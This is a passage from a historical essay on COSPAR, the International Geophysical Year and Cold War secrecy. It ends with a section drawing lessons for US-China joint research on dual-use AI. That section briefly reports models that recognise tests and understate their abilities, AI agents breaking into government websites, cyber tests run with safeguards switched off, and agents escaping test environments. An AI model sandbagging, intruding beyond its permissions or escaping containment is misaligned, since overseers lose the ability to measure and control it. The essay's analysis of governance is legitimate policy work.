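The offer was generous, and it also served American policy. NSC 5814, a National Security Council paper of June 1958 quoted by Logsdon, called cooperation desirable for scientific, political and psychological reasons and expressed hope that it would enhance the country's position as a leader in the peaceful uses of space. The delegation released Porter's letter on the day he wrote it, and the New York Times reported it under a headline about American aid to the world. Four days later the UN official who had taken an interest in COSPAR noted that the offer fitted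 the UN's aims, but wanted early links between the UN and COSPAR to prevent a shift towards national competition.

### Ariel 1

British scientists had been discussing joint projects with the Americans before Porter's letter. On 12 May the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, announced that a delegation under the physicist Harrie Massey would go to the United States. It met NASA's staff from 25 June to 3 July, and the two sides agreed in principle on a programme. Massey and Glennan, NASA's administrator, confirmed it by letter. The two governments did not exchange formal diplomatic notes until September 1961.

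Ariel 1, the first result of the American offer and the first international satellite that NASA launched, went into orbit on 26 April 1962. NASA built the satellite, which carried British instruments. Its Thor-Delta rocket had a first stage derived from the Air Force's Thor missile. In July, the American nuclear weapons test Starfish Prime damaged the satellite.

Ariel 1 owed its start partly to COSPAR, but COSPAR did not manage it. Porter had proposed that the committee choose an entire payload, and Logsdon writes that COSPAR soon proved poorly suited to coordinating missions. Its charter was probably part of the reason, because a body that could not recommend specific help from one nation to another would have struggled to choose whose experiments the Americans should fly. COSPAR also had no engineers to assemble a satellite. NASA instead dealt with one government at a time, and Canada's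 Alouette 1 followed Ariel within months.

NASA soon had standard terms for such projects. Each country named a central agency to negotiate and paid for its own share. The partners worked on a specific project of interest to both sides and published the scientific results. Later NASA also insisted that the connections between each country's equipment be simple. Logsdon explains that this rule first made projects easier to manage and later helped prevent unwanted transfers of technology. COSPAR had left launcher engineering out of its discussions, and the rule let NASA limit what partners learned about engineering even when they were building a satellite together.

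### Common procedures and missing information

The agenda in The Hague had included data exchange, tracking and radio frequencies. COSPAR's members later agreed on common forms for reporting rocket and satellite data. The Spacewarn network passed launch announcements and orbital information between countries. COSPAR also took over the system for designating satellites, in which Sputnik 3 had been 1958δ. The designations have used numbers instead of Greek letters since 1963, and are still called COSPAR IDs. In 1961 the committee published a reference model of the upper atmosphere, so that scientists everywhere could compare their measurements with the same figures.

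COSPAR's meetings grew quickly after its first space science symposium, held in Nice in January 1960. In 1964, 430 people registered for its meeting in Florence, and by about that time COSPAR had thirty national members.

All of these procedures relied on information that governments had already chosen to release. COSPAR did not get advance notice of Soviet launches. According to *The Academy of Sciences Stakes a Claim*, Blagonravov teased his hosts in Washington the morning after Sputnik for talking so much about a satellite before they had one in orbit. The Soviet government continued to announce launches only after they had taken place. In 1961 the UN General Assembly asked countries to report their launches for a public register, but the register also listed satellites only once they were in orbit.

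In 1963 Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programmes, listed eight complaints about Soviet conduct in COSPAR. Soviet members had not supplied promised information about their sounding rockets. They had given no specific details of their radio tracking stations or of the Kosmos satellites, some of which were for reconnaissance. They had also asked for a discussion on sterilising planetary probes, then brought no papers to it. American delegates were not offering details of their own intelligence satellites, Corona and GRAB, either. Frutkin was writing for colleagues in the rival American programme, and two years later he judged the Soviet side somewhat less harshly.

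Direct talks between the United States and the Soviet Union ran into the same difficulty. In 1962 President Kennedy proposed joint projects to Khrushchev, who agreed but said their scale would depend partly on progress in disarmament. Ezell and Ezell (1978) report in *The Partnership* that the negotiators considered holding their technical talks during COSPAR's meeting in Washington that spring. They met instead in Geneva, alongside a UN subcommittee, and agreed that each country would launch a satellite to measure the Earth's magnetic field and that they would exchange the results.

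The Soviet side then refused to say exactly where its satellite had been when it took each reading, apparently because the positions would show how well its tracking equipment worked. This made the readings much less useful. The Earth's magnetic field weakens roughly with the cube of the distance from the Earth's centre, so a 10-kilometre error in a low satellite's height changes the expected value by about 0.4%. A magnetometer could measure far smaller differences, but scientists needed accurate positions to interpret them.

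### Rules that needed engineering

Some scientific problems extended beyond the charter's limits. In 1962 COSPAR formed a group under the Indian physicist Vikram Sarabhai to study experiments in space that might harm other research. Its subjects included rocket exhaust and the effect of high-altitude nuclear explosions on the radiation belts. COSPAR was examining the consequences of military tests, although it had no say over whether governments carried them out. Soviet members missed the group's first two meetings, but at the UN in May 1963 Blagonravov attacked the American explosions and asked for COSPAR to study such experiments.

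COSPAR's longest task was to keep spacecraft from carrying microbes to other planets, where they might ruin the search for life. In 1969 it reaffirmed the goal of limiting the total probability of contaminating a planet such as Mars to one in 1,000 over a period of exploration ending in 1988. It expected about 100 missions, so an equal division of the limit allowed each a probability of about one in 100,000. A single lander with a probability of one in 100 would exceed the limit for all the missions combined by a factor of ten.

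To tell whether a mission met the contamination target, other countries needed to know how its engineers had cleaned, heated and assembled the spacecraft. The United States described its methods in detail. The Soviet Union said only that it would decontaminate its spacecraft, and other countries had to trust that it did.

### Did leaving out rockets make COSPAR last?

COSPAR would probably have lost the Soviet Union, and perhaps the United States, if it had made launcher details a condition of membership. Both powers wanted to hide their launchers, and the Soviet Union had already declined to describe its larger research rockets for the IGY.

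But excluding rockets was not enough to keep the Soviet Union in COSPAR. Within five months of the founding, Fedorov threatened to leave because he objected to the membership. The UN's space committee did not ask for missile designs either, yet the Soviet Union boycotted it. Porter's membership rule and the paired vice-presidents ended the COSPAR crisis. Soviet members later withheld information on subjects well within the charter, such as tracking, but kept their seats because COSPAR did not penalise them. Leaving out rockets was probably necessary, but COSPAR also lasted because it gave both powers a secure position and demanded little from them.

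A harsher view is that COSPAR became a place for the two countries to show off. Fedorov's argument over seats, the publicity for Porter's letter and the Soviet habit of bringing disputes about nuclear testing into COSPAR meetings all support this view. Yet the wish to show off could also lead to the sharing of information. In November 1975, a month after Soviet spacecraft had landed on Venus, NASA asked in writing for a briefing to help plan its own mission. *Soviet Space Cooperation on Lunar Planetary Activities* reports that NASA received no formal answer, but that Soviet scientists presented information about the landings the following June at COSPAR's meeting in Philadelphia. There they had an audience, and NASA's planners got some of what they had asked for.

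### COSPAR since 2022

COSPAR's assemblies now attract 2,000 to 3,000 people. COSPAR still advises space agencies on planetary protection, and its aims include working with the UN on space weather and debris. In March 2026 Kuwait joined, and COSPAR signed a statement on responsible conduct in space that the European Space Agency had promoted, according to COSPAR's *News archive*.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some international organisations limited or suspended Russian participation, but COSPAR did not. Its president, Len Fisk, expressed dismay at the invasion in a statement but called the exclusion of important scientific communities "detrimental to all". That March he said Russian scientists could attend the summer assembly in Athens, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *COSPAR President Says All Space Scientists, Including Russians, Welcome at July Meeting* (2022). He added that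 COSPAR would not encourage joint projects with Russia as it had before.

IAF's *COSPAR 2026* names the agencies at a discussion among space leaders at the 2026 assembly in Florence. They include those of the United States, Europe, Japan and India, as well as China's National Space Science Center, but no Russian agency. This absence is a sign of distance between the Russian agency and the others, but Russian scientists could still have attended the assembly as individuals.

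## How far national security shaped the Geophysical Year

COSPAR continued a style of cooperation that scientists had developed during the IGY. Historians still disagree about how far that cooperation was the scientists' own and how far it served the officials who supported it. Recent popular accounts emphasize the scientists' role. *Data Crunching in the International Geophysical Year 1957–58*, based on a 2025 talk to slide-rule collectors, calls the IGY "an oasis of optimism for humankind", and *The International Geophysical Year* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, presents it as a turning point for science in an era of rivalry. Historians who have used declassified papers usually give national security a larger role.

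The claim that national security shaped the IGY could mean that security concerns led to the Year, motivated its funding, determined what scientists measured, settled whether there would be a satellite, or limited what scientists shared. These claims need different evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

### Who started the Year

In *Science, Cold War and the American state*, Needell (2000) presents Lloyd Berkner as a broker between American scientists and the armed services, the State Department and the CIA. Berkner proposed the IGY, so if he was thinking of intelligence at the time, the Year had a partly secret origin.

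The main evidence is a report Berkner wrote for the State Department. In January 1949 the National Security Council made the department chiefly responsible for collecting basic scientific information abroad, and the secretary of state asked Berkner how it should organise the work. Lexow, in *The Science Attaché Program*, an internal CIA article from 1966, says that Berkner's committee reported in April 1950. The committee recommended a science office in Washington and science attachés in about fifteen embassies. A classified annex dealt with intelligence and recognised that the attachés would have to be mainly responsible for it.

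The public version had a different emphasis. In it, Berkner limited the attachés to information that was unclassified or, if classified, legitimately available, and told them to encourage exchange in both directions: "If the attempt is made to get without giving, the sources dry up." Newspapers described the proposed science office as something like an intelligence agency, and Physics Today's *Science and Foreign Relations* objected in August 1950 that Berkner had meant nothing of the kind. The magazine summarised the published text fairly, but the reporters had guessed part of what was in the annex.

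Berkner proposed the Year at the dinner at Van Allen's house, in the same month that his committee finished working out how the government could learn more from foreign science. Van Allen recalled that over brandy Berkner asked Chapman, "Sydney, don't you think that it is about time for another international polar year?" J. Wallace Joyce, who was on loan from the Navy to lead the survey group for the committee's report, was also at the table.

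This shows that Berkner had a motive, but not that he acted on it. His committee did not discuss sending attachés to Communist countries. If he had wanted the Year mainly to learn about Soviet science, he would presumably have tried to bring Soviet scientists in early, but Bulkeley finds that the first verifiable invitation to the Soviet Academy went out on 8 September 1952, almost two and a half years after the dinner. Chapman told Berkner that he had been thinking along the same lines, and two earlier polar years and an approaching peak in solar activity gave geophysicists reason enough to want such a year. Berkner's government work probably made the idea more attractive to him and gave him the contacts to promote it, but the idea did not depend on that work.

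### Whether paying meant directing

In the United States most of the IGY's sciences had a civilian budget. Korsmo describes a programme built from the proposals of several hundred scientists, and Physics Today's *International Geophysical Year* (1955) reports that the National Science Foundation administered the money from Congress. The satellite was the major exception, and by May 1957 its estimated cost had reached $100 million, nearly eight times the $13 million that Congress had authorised for the IGY in 1954. The programme therefore looks much more military when measured by spending than by the number of observing stations.

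The armed services also paid for work that helped the Year, including the 1950 meeting at the California Institute of Technology where Berkner and Chapman first tried the idea on a larger group. It is harder to say how much control this funding gave them. The science attachés are a useful test, because the government had given them an intelligence task from the start. Lexow reviewed the programme after it had run, with interruptions, for about fifteen years and judged it "found wanting" from the intelligence point of view. One attaché had spent all his time helping American and local scientists, and another had mostly arranged exchanges and meetings. None worked in a Communist country. Some scientists refused the job when they learned that it involved intelligence, and those who accepted tended to follow their own interests.

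The Navy had more control over its satellite geodesy because it had set a numerical target for the accuracy it needed and could stop paying once the laboratory met it. The State Department had set no such target for its attachés, nor did Congress set one for the IGY's glaciologists.

In the Soviet Union the state paid for everything, so the source of the money is weak evidence of its purpose. Soviet geophysicists complained more of neglect than of control. In November 1956 the Academy took emergency action because the directors of research institutes were spending IGY money on other things. Even so, about fifty stations were not finished on time. A report on these failures blamed Communist Party officials for not seeing the risk to national prestige. Bulkeley also describes the finance ministry's complaints about massive overspending.

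This episode fits well with Korsmo's view that scientific and national interests were so mixed during the Year that it is "difficult to see where one began and the other ended". She describes many small decisions by many groups rather than one grand plan. Scientists used their governments' interest in prestige to get things they already wanted. Soviet scientists did this to get their stations finished, much as Berkner and Spilhaus had in Rome to get a satellite.

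### What scientists measured, and where

Korsmo calls the Pentagon's Research and Development Board, where Berkner had worked, an incubator for the IGY, because its panels and working groups had looked into every IGY topic five to ten years earlier. Many panel members later joined IGY committees. The armed services had practical reasons to be interested. The geographer Paul Siple told an Army colleague that the Arctic offered "a straight line of attack" to the enemy's centres, and the Navy expected to have to fight among sea ice.

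This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the military chose the IGY's subjects. The board had hundreds of panels and groups covering all the physical, medical, biological and geophysical sciences, so it would probably have had one for almost any topic the IGY picked. Scientists had also studied the aurora, magnetism and the weather long before the Pentagon existed, in the polar year of 1882–83.

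The layout of stations for studying the ionosphere is a more specific case. In late 1950 one of the board's panels recommended a chain of stations running north to south near 75 degrees west, through Canada, the United States and the west coast of South America. Two years later the IGY's plans included two more such chains, one through Europe and one through the Far East. The defence panel does seem to have influenced this design, although it gave the scientific reason that existing stations were too unevenly spread for scientists to explain the ionosphere. The decision to study the whole planet owed more to Johannes Egedal, a Danish meteorologist, who argued at a meeting in Brussels in August 1951 for observations all over the Earth and later suggested the new name to Chapman.

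American officials tried hardest to change the programme in Antarctica. In Rome in 1954, CSAGI asked as many countries as possible to set up stations on the continent, and the Soviet delegates said they hoped to send an expedition. The American government had long wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of Antarctica. According to Bulkeley, the Operations Coordinating Board, which handled much of the administration's Cold War policy, formed a working group to find a way, and Berkner, who ran CSAGI's Antarctic planning, cooperated with it.

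He planned to fill the gaps on the map before the Soviet committee could formally offer to. In February 1955 he asked for a planning meeting in Paris, limited to the eight national committees that had already announced expeditions. He wanted the geodesy and geophysics union to hold it, because CSAGI would have had to tell every national committee, including the Soviet one. But the union's secretary, Georges Laclavère, was away at his tea plantation in India, and the meeting slipped from May to July. The Soviet Academy had recently joined the union, and Laclavère had to consider his future dealings with it. In June he sent the papers to the Soviet geophysicist Vladimir Belousov.

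The Soviet Academy had just asked for two sites when the meeting opened. The Americans promised an extra station at one of them, the Knox Coast, and Norway took the other. Belousov arrived on the third day, argued for the Knox Coast and finally accepted sites in the much harsher interior. Soviet teams opened Vostok there, at an altitude of 3,500 metres, in December 1957.

Berkner helped his government try to exclude colleagues from a programme he had invited the world to join, which is good evidence against any account in which scientists simply used governments for their own ends. But the attempt failed, and its main effects were to add stations and change which country ran them. It doesn't seem to have changed what the instruments measured.

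### The deleted words in NSC 5520

National security had the most influence on the decision to build a satellite. In the mid-1980s, Walter McDougall and the Eisenhower biographer Stephen Ambrose argued that Eisenhower's government had approved the IGY satellite to establish a right of overflight. They worked from the censored copy of NSC 5520 and guessed that the deleted passages connected the satellite to intelligence.

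Hall (1992), in *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, called the scientific satellite a "stalking horse" for the military one, meaning a harmless front for the government's real aim. He traced the idea to the intelligence section of the Killian panel's 1955 report on surprise attack. His text explicitly links that report to freedom of space and cites the pages, although Day, who later collected many of the documents, writes in The Space Review that Hall did not make the link. Most readers could not have checked the reference because the intelligence section was still secret.

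Documents that emerged over the next few years proved that McDougall and Ambrose had guessed correctly. Day obtained the complete copy of NSC 5520, which confirmed the connection, and found supporting papers among State Department files declassified in the mid-1990s. In the late 1990s the Eisenhower Library released the panel's intelligence section, apart from a short passage about collecting intelligence in the Arctic.

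The new documents confirmed only part of what McDougall had suggested. He also thought the administration had knowingly accepted the risk that the Soviet Union would launch first, since a Soviet satellite would also set a precedent for overflight. Few historians have accepted this, because nobody has found direct documentary evidence for it. Day found Pentagon papers from 1956 and 1957 in which von Braun asked officials to reverse the choice of Vanguard and they refused. McDougall's theory would explain the refusal, but so would ordinary reluctance to reopen a decision just because the loser disliked it. The releases also did not support his idea that overflight had settled the choice of rocket, and Neufeld's study of the Stewart Committee undermined it.

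Soviet documents weakened the political explanation for Sputnik. In 1981 James Oberg argued that Khrushchev had wanted the satellite in order to impress his rivals and prove that he had a long-range missile, but Oberg and other Western writers had little to go on except hearsay. Once Russian archives opened, historians found that Korolev had lobbied an uninterested leadership and that Khrushchev had discovered the satellite's political value only after the launch. The archives showed little of the hidden planning that secret files had revealed in Washington.

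### Overflight, prestige or science

The declassified papers prove that overflight was one reason for the satellite, but not that it was the main one. Kenneth Osgood puts more weight on prestige and psychological warfare, and the same policy paper supports him with its prediction of "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for the first country to launch. Rockefeller's annex was largely about how the satellite would look to the world.

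Neither prestige nor overflight explains the policy by itself. In 1956 the Pentagon told the Army to make no plans for satellites, whereas a government interested only in prestige would have kept the Army's rocket ready as well as the Navy's. Officials also based their planning on an orbit that never crossed the Soviet Union, which a government interested only in overflight would hardly have done.

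Day also found papers in which senior officials argued that a satellite with a clear scientific purpose was worth more than being first. In his reading, they expected its combined scientific and propaganda value to exceed the propaganda value of a stunt. Respectable science could also serve the goal of overflight by helping to persuade other countries to accept satellites overhead. By June 1958 the Council was explicitly linking persuasion to reconnaissance. Hall quotes a directive calling for a political framework that would place American reconnaissance satellites in the most favourable "political and psychological context".

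Bulkeley is more sceptical of the accepted histories of spaceflight, which he criticised in a 1991 book. In his later work on the Soviet IGY, he finds that the more effective lobby for satellites was rocket engineers in the Soviet Union and scientists in the United States. The dates support him on the American side, because the scientists at Rome asked for a satellite four months before the Killian panel did.

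In March 1948 a group of civilian scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that a satellite was technically feasible, but that nobody had shown a military or scientific use worth its cost. Hall describes how that verdict limited satellites to paper studies. By 1955 the scientists had a better case and a deadline, and Eisenhower's advisers had a new reason to approve a satellite. The government might still have launched a small one without the scientists, since the Killian panel wanted it as a precedent, but the scientists would probably have had to wait if the government had not been interested in overflight and prestige. National security was therefore probably the reason the United States agreed to pay for a satellite in 1955, though scientists decided much of what it would measure.

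### Does the satellite stand for the whole Year?

McDougall, Ambrose, Hall and Day wrote about space policy, and most of what they proved concerns one project. Their findings don't extend easily to seismologists and oceanographers. About 63% of the IGY's fixed stations belonged to countries other than the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Station counts are biased because they give a small weather post the same weight as a large observatory, but the overflight papers don't concern most of these stations.

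Needell describes the Sputnik and Vanguard programmes as "nominally devoted" to the IGY. This is fair to Sputnik 1, which carried hardly any scientific equipment because Korolev wanted to launch before the Americans, but less fair to the satellites that followed. Sputnik 3 carried a large set of instruments, and Explorer 1's counter led to the IGY's best-known discovery.

Secrecy badly limited the exchange of information about rockets and satellites, but Soviet geophysicists were sharing a great deal compared with 1949. Governments still classified many geophysical measurements when the IGY's organisers began their work. In March 1949 Stalin had presided over a Politburo meeting about the state of Soviet geology, partly because of fears that information about uranium reserves was leaving the country. Several leading geologists lost their posts in the purge that followed, and at least four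 died under interrogation or in the camps. Belousov was reprimanded for citing foreign authorities as the equals of Soviet ones. Less than six years later he was in Rome, offering Soviet participation in every part of the Year.

The Soviet committee took no part in one IGY field, nuclear radiation. Secrecy is the obvious explanation, but Bulkeley does not give a reason.

### What the scientists knew

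The story that scientists ran the Year for their own purposes comes partly from people who could not have known about NSC 5520. Walter Sullivan of the New York Times published the standard contemporary history, *Assault on the Unknown*, in 1961. He had helped break the Argus story and knew more about military secrecy than most reporters, but he was also close to his subject. Nauenberg (2008), in *Insider notes on the International Geophysical Year*, says Sullivan and Kaplan were both "instrumental" in preparing the Year.

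Chapman seems to have taken American openness largely at face value. When Sputnik was launched, he contrasted the Americans, who had kept the world informed of "much of their plans", with the Soviets, who had worked in silence. Other participants knew that colleagues abroad were a source of intelligence. In his 1991 book, Bulkeley reported that Hugh Odishaw, who ran the American IGY committee's staff, required American participants to send him any Soviet scientific documents they obtained.

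Some delegates also watched their Soviet counterparts closely. Peter Wyckoff, head of an Air Force atmospheric physics laboratory, attended CSAGI's 1955 meeting in Brussels. Korsmo quotes his report on a Soviet observer named Pinus, who gave the working group the impression that he spoke no English. At an embassy reception, Wyckoff thanked Pinus for the invitation, and Pinus replied in perfect English and walked away. Wyckoff concluded that the Soviet Union must have a satellite programme it was not discussing. Soviet leaders had agreed to a satellite only a month earlier, and their scientists had barely begun to plan the experiments.

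What scientists knew about the government's purposes matters little to historians who care about consequences, since a measurement is just as useful to a navy if the person who made it was thinking only of the ionosphere. It matters much more to anyone asking whether the scientists freely agreed to what they were part of. Berkner could agree to the government's purposes because he knew them, but a researcher in Quito who helped run a tracking station almost certainly didn't know them and so could not agree.

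### What the files could still settle

On the American side, Odishaw's papers might show whether he passed the Soviet documents to the CIA or just kept them for his committee. The CIA's records on Berkner, which it was still withholding in 2015, would show how closely he worked with the agency while planning the Year. The passage missing from the Killian panel's report, which concerns intelligence collection in the Arctic, may also matter. The United States later ran IGY stations on drifting ice there, and without the passage nobody can tell whether the stations were connected to the intelligence collection. Day admits that he and other space historians stopped looking for documents from these years once they considered the overflight theory proven.

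The gaps in the Soviet record are larger. The Academy's records of its decision to join are sparse. They show that one department answered the 1952 invitation warmly within months, while another did nothing until the Academy's chief secretary sent a reminder. Senior figures avoided taking sides until after Stalin's death. Bulkeley connects the final decision with a broader change in foreign policy, because the Soviet Union was joining UNESCO at about the same time. He could not establish how the IGY fitted into the Academy's five-year plans, or why the two rocket scientists expected in Barcelona in 1956 never arrived. The answers might be in Party and Defence Ministry files. Those files might also show what Soviet officers thought about sending ionospheric measurements abroad, when their own radio communications depended on the ionosphere.

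## What the case implies for joint research on dual-use AI

Scientists and officials are now discussing whether rival countries can do joint research on artificial intelligence (AI), another technology with both civilian and military uses. They usually look to precedents other than the IGY. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions proposals modelled on institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the physics laboratory CERN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Belfer Center's *Arctic Technical Cooperation Amid Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2026) draws lessons from Cold War science, including the IGY, but applies them to the Arctic. No published comparison of the IGY with AI seems to exist, so the one made here has not yet faced criticism.

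The implications for joint research on dual-use AI depend on four features of the International Geophysical Year. Scientists shared results while governments kept the launch rockets secret, outsiders could track any satellite, measurements that looked harmless helped to aim missiles, and hidden purposes, such as monitoring the Argus nuclear tests, became public.

### Cooperation in late 2026

On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The name in the Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments also agreed to set up a channel for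 reporting AI incidents.

In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks should let the two sides share best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation". Officials had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this.

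Scientists have got further. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore and agreed on a list of research topics, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) updated the list after a second meeting in May 2026. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They wrote it to accompany the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science whose 2024 interim edition involved 30 countries, including the United States and China.

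*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of the question. It distinguishes coordination, in which countries agree on goals and pursue them in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. By these definitions, the IGY was mostly coordination, and so is the Singapore Consensus.

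Governments collaborate on testing AI, but mainly with their allies. A network of government AI institutes finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members, which include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China.

### Sharing findings without the model

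A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so the weights and the methods used to train them are the closest equivalent of the launcher, which IGY scientists left out of their exchanges.

Some AI safety research does not require anyone to reveal secrets. A company could explain how it removes weapons-related material from its training data, and a foreign company could apply the same method to its own data. Bucknall and colleagues give a Cold War example that is closer to AI safety than anything in the IGY. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of a lock that prevents unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

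Test results are harder to share usefully. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a US government centre. Scale tested about 30 leading models and reported that they generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67%. It withheld the test data because models learn from widely circulated tests and then score too well.

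Publishing a test's questions can ruin the test. That is a better reason for secrecy than the Soviet Union had for hiding Sputnik 2's telemetry code, since publishing the code would not have altered the satellite's readings. The effect on outsiders is similar, however, because they have to take the published score on trust.

A third party could help. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a new programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which some participants submit test questions and others submit models. The institute runs the models on the questions and reports the scores, and the developers cannot train on the questions. An arrangement like this might have ended the standoff described in "Sharing orbits, radio signals and scientific results", in which Australia held the recordings and the Soviet Union held the code. But both sides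 would have to trust whoever held the material, and China is unlikely to send an unreleased model to an American agency.

### What outsiders can observe

Anyone with a suitable radio could follow Sputnik, but a training run takes place inside a data centre and leaves behind a file. Outsiders can at best estimate how much calculation went into it:

C = N × s × u × t

where N is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each can perform per second, u is the fraction of that speed they actually reach, and t is the time in seconds.

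Suppose an outsider works out from a data centre's power supply that it holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips run at 40% of full speed for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. But the outsider does not know the actual percentage, and the total at 60% is three times the total at 20%. Nobody can tell from the electricity bill, either, whether the chips trained one model, trained ten, or only answered customers' questions.

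*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a way around this. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of operations in a training run, track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Its supporters concede that new development methods could weaken the scheme. If developers learned to get the same ability from fewer operations, a limit set today would gradually stop covering the models it was meant to restrict.

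Inspectors would need to enter the data centres or rely on devices built into the chips. Bucknall and colleagues describe these methods as still at an early stage, and warn that an inspector counting chips could also learn about the building's security. An AI programme would therefore have to negotiate for the kind of information that IGY observers could collect with an aerial.

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can observe much more, because anyone can send it questions. However, Casper and colleagues list research on models that can recognise a test and may then understate their abilities. Observers in the IGY did not have this problem, because a satellite followed the same orbit whether or not anyone was watching. Testing the public version also gives outsiders little information about any stronger model that the company is using only internally.

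Accidents are sometimes visible too. Veja reports that OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites. The owners of a site may notice an intruder without knowing who sent it or why, like the observers at Apia who saw an aurora where there should not have been one. If the intruder came from a rival country, officials might mistake a test gone wrong for an attack.

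The incident channel could help with this problem. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* says economic officials had discussed early warnings of threats before the September summit. Such a warning would somewhat embarrass the sender but reveal little about its models.

### Which safety research also adds capability

"The shape of the Earth and the aiming of missiles" describes how an openly published field of science served weapons. Several kinds of AI safety research also help make models more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This can improve both safety and performance.

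They assess four areas of research against four risks, which the following table condenses:

| Area | Raises everyone's capabilities | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Allows sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification (checking claims about a system) | Unlikely | Little, if both sides already know what they are checking | Possible, especially during inspections | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance |
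| Protocols (shared procedures and standards) | Very unlikely | Very little | Little, if national security topics are left out | No access to systems, but countries may bend standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Possible | Possible, but partners might notice | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computers, or hidden flaws |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Mostly indirect | Yes, for some methods | Yes, for subjects such as cyberattack | Depends on how much access partners get |

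They conclude that verification and protocols may suit cooperation best, though they do not think countries should avoid the other two.

Bucknall and colleagues have good reason to be cautious about evaluations. To find the most a model can do, testers look for instructions that bring out its best performance. In their example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks. A tester could therefore give away a valuable method in a single line of a report. A precise score for a dangerous ability can also give a target to developers who want that ability.

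The assessment is careful, but it rests mainly on reasoning about each area, and the history of geodesy suggests that such reasoning can miss risks. A committee reviewing Guier and Weiffenbach's work on Sputnik's signals in October 1957 would probably have judged it harmless.

The same history suggests considering the level of detail as well as the subject. The published figure for the Earth's bulge was too coarse to help much in aiming a missile. Similarly, a paper showing that a type of safeguard fails about a third of the time would mainly help the safeguard's designers, but publishing the exact wording that defeats it would help attackers immediately.

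The contributors in Singapore are more confident. Casper and colleagues write that sharing much of what researchers learn "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". They cite Bucknall and colleagues for the idea that safety is often a mutual interest, but that paper finds that the competitive cost varies a good deal between areas. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that joint safety research could spread dual-use technology and give leading companies a reason to do less safety work of their own.

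### If one partner had a hidden purpose

"The radiation belts and the secret nuclear tests of Project Argus" describes how a secret weapons experiment used IGY tracking networks and became public within seven months. A partner in a joint AI programme might likewise secretly use shared tests to improve its own cyberweapons, or plant a flaw in jointly written verification software so that it could later break an agreement unnoticed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

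Discovery did little damage in 1959, partly because the IGY was already over and the United States no longer needed its volunteers' help. A continuing AI programme would be more vulnerable. If a partner secretly trained its models on the shared test questions, its scores would be worthless for as long as the cheating lasted, and the other partners would not know which results to discard.

Suspicion of spying may be enough to make scientists stop cooperating with foreign colleagues, whether or not it is justified. The Belfer Center reports that the Russian government recently alleged that research supplied to an Arctic monitoring programme had helped Norwegian intelligence. In September 2025 Russia passed a law letting its security services monitor scientific institutions' dealings with foreigners.

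COSPAR survived the Starfish Prime explosion and years of complaints about Soviet secrecy because the United States and the Soviet Union both still wanted to be members. A joint AI programme might also survive a scandal if its members needed its incident warnings or common standards. It would have a better chance if they had admitted from the start that their security services would read the results. Britain's AI Security Institute says publicly that the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, helped it to secure its tests. A foreign partner might dislike that connection but could hardly claim that it had been hidden.

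### Sorting the parts of a joint cyber evaluation

Cyberattack is a difficult subject for a joint test because each side wants to learn what AI can do without teaching the other. A recent British test illustrates the kind of results they would have to decide whether to share. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Two OpenAI models broke through it, one in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from assisting attackers.

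Suppose the British institute and a Chinese laboratory agreed to measure the same ability, each testing its own country's models on its own premises. They might divide the information like this:

| Part of the evaluation | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring rules, time limits, number of attempts, and whether there were defenders or safeguards | Share before the test | Nobody can interpret a score without them |
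| General methods for keeping agents inside the test | Share before the test | They prevent accidents and add little to attack skills |
| Any escape from the test | Share at once | Other people's systems may be in danger |
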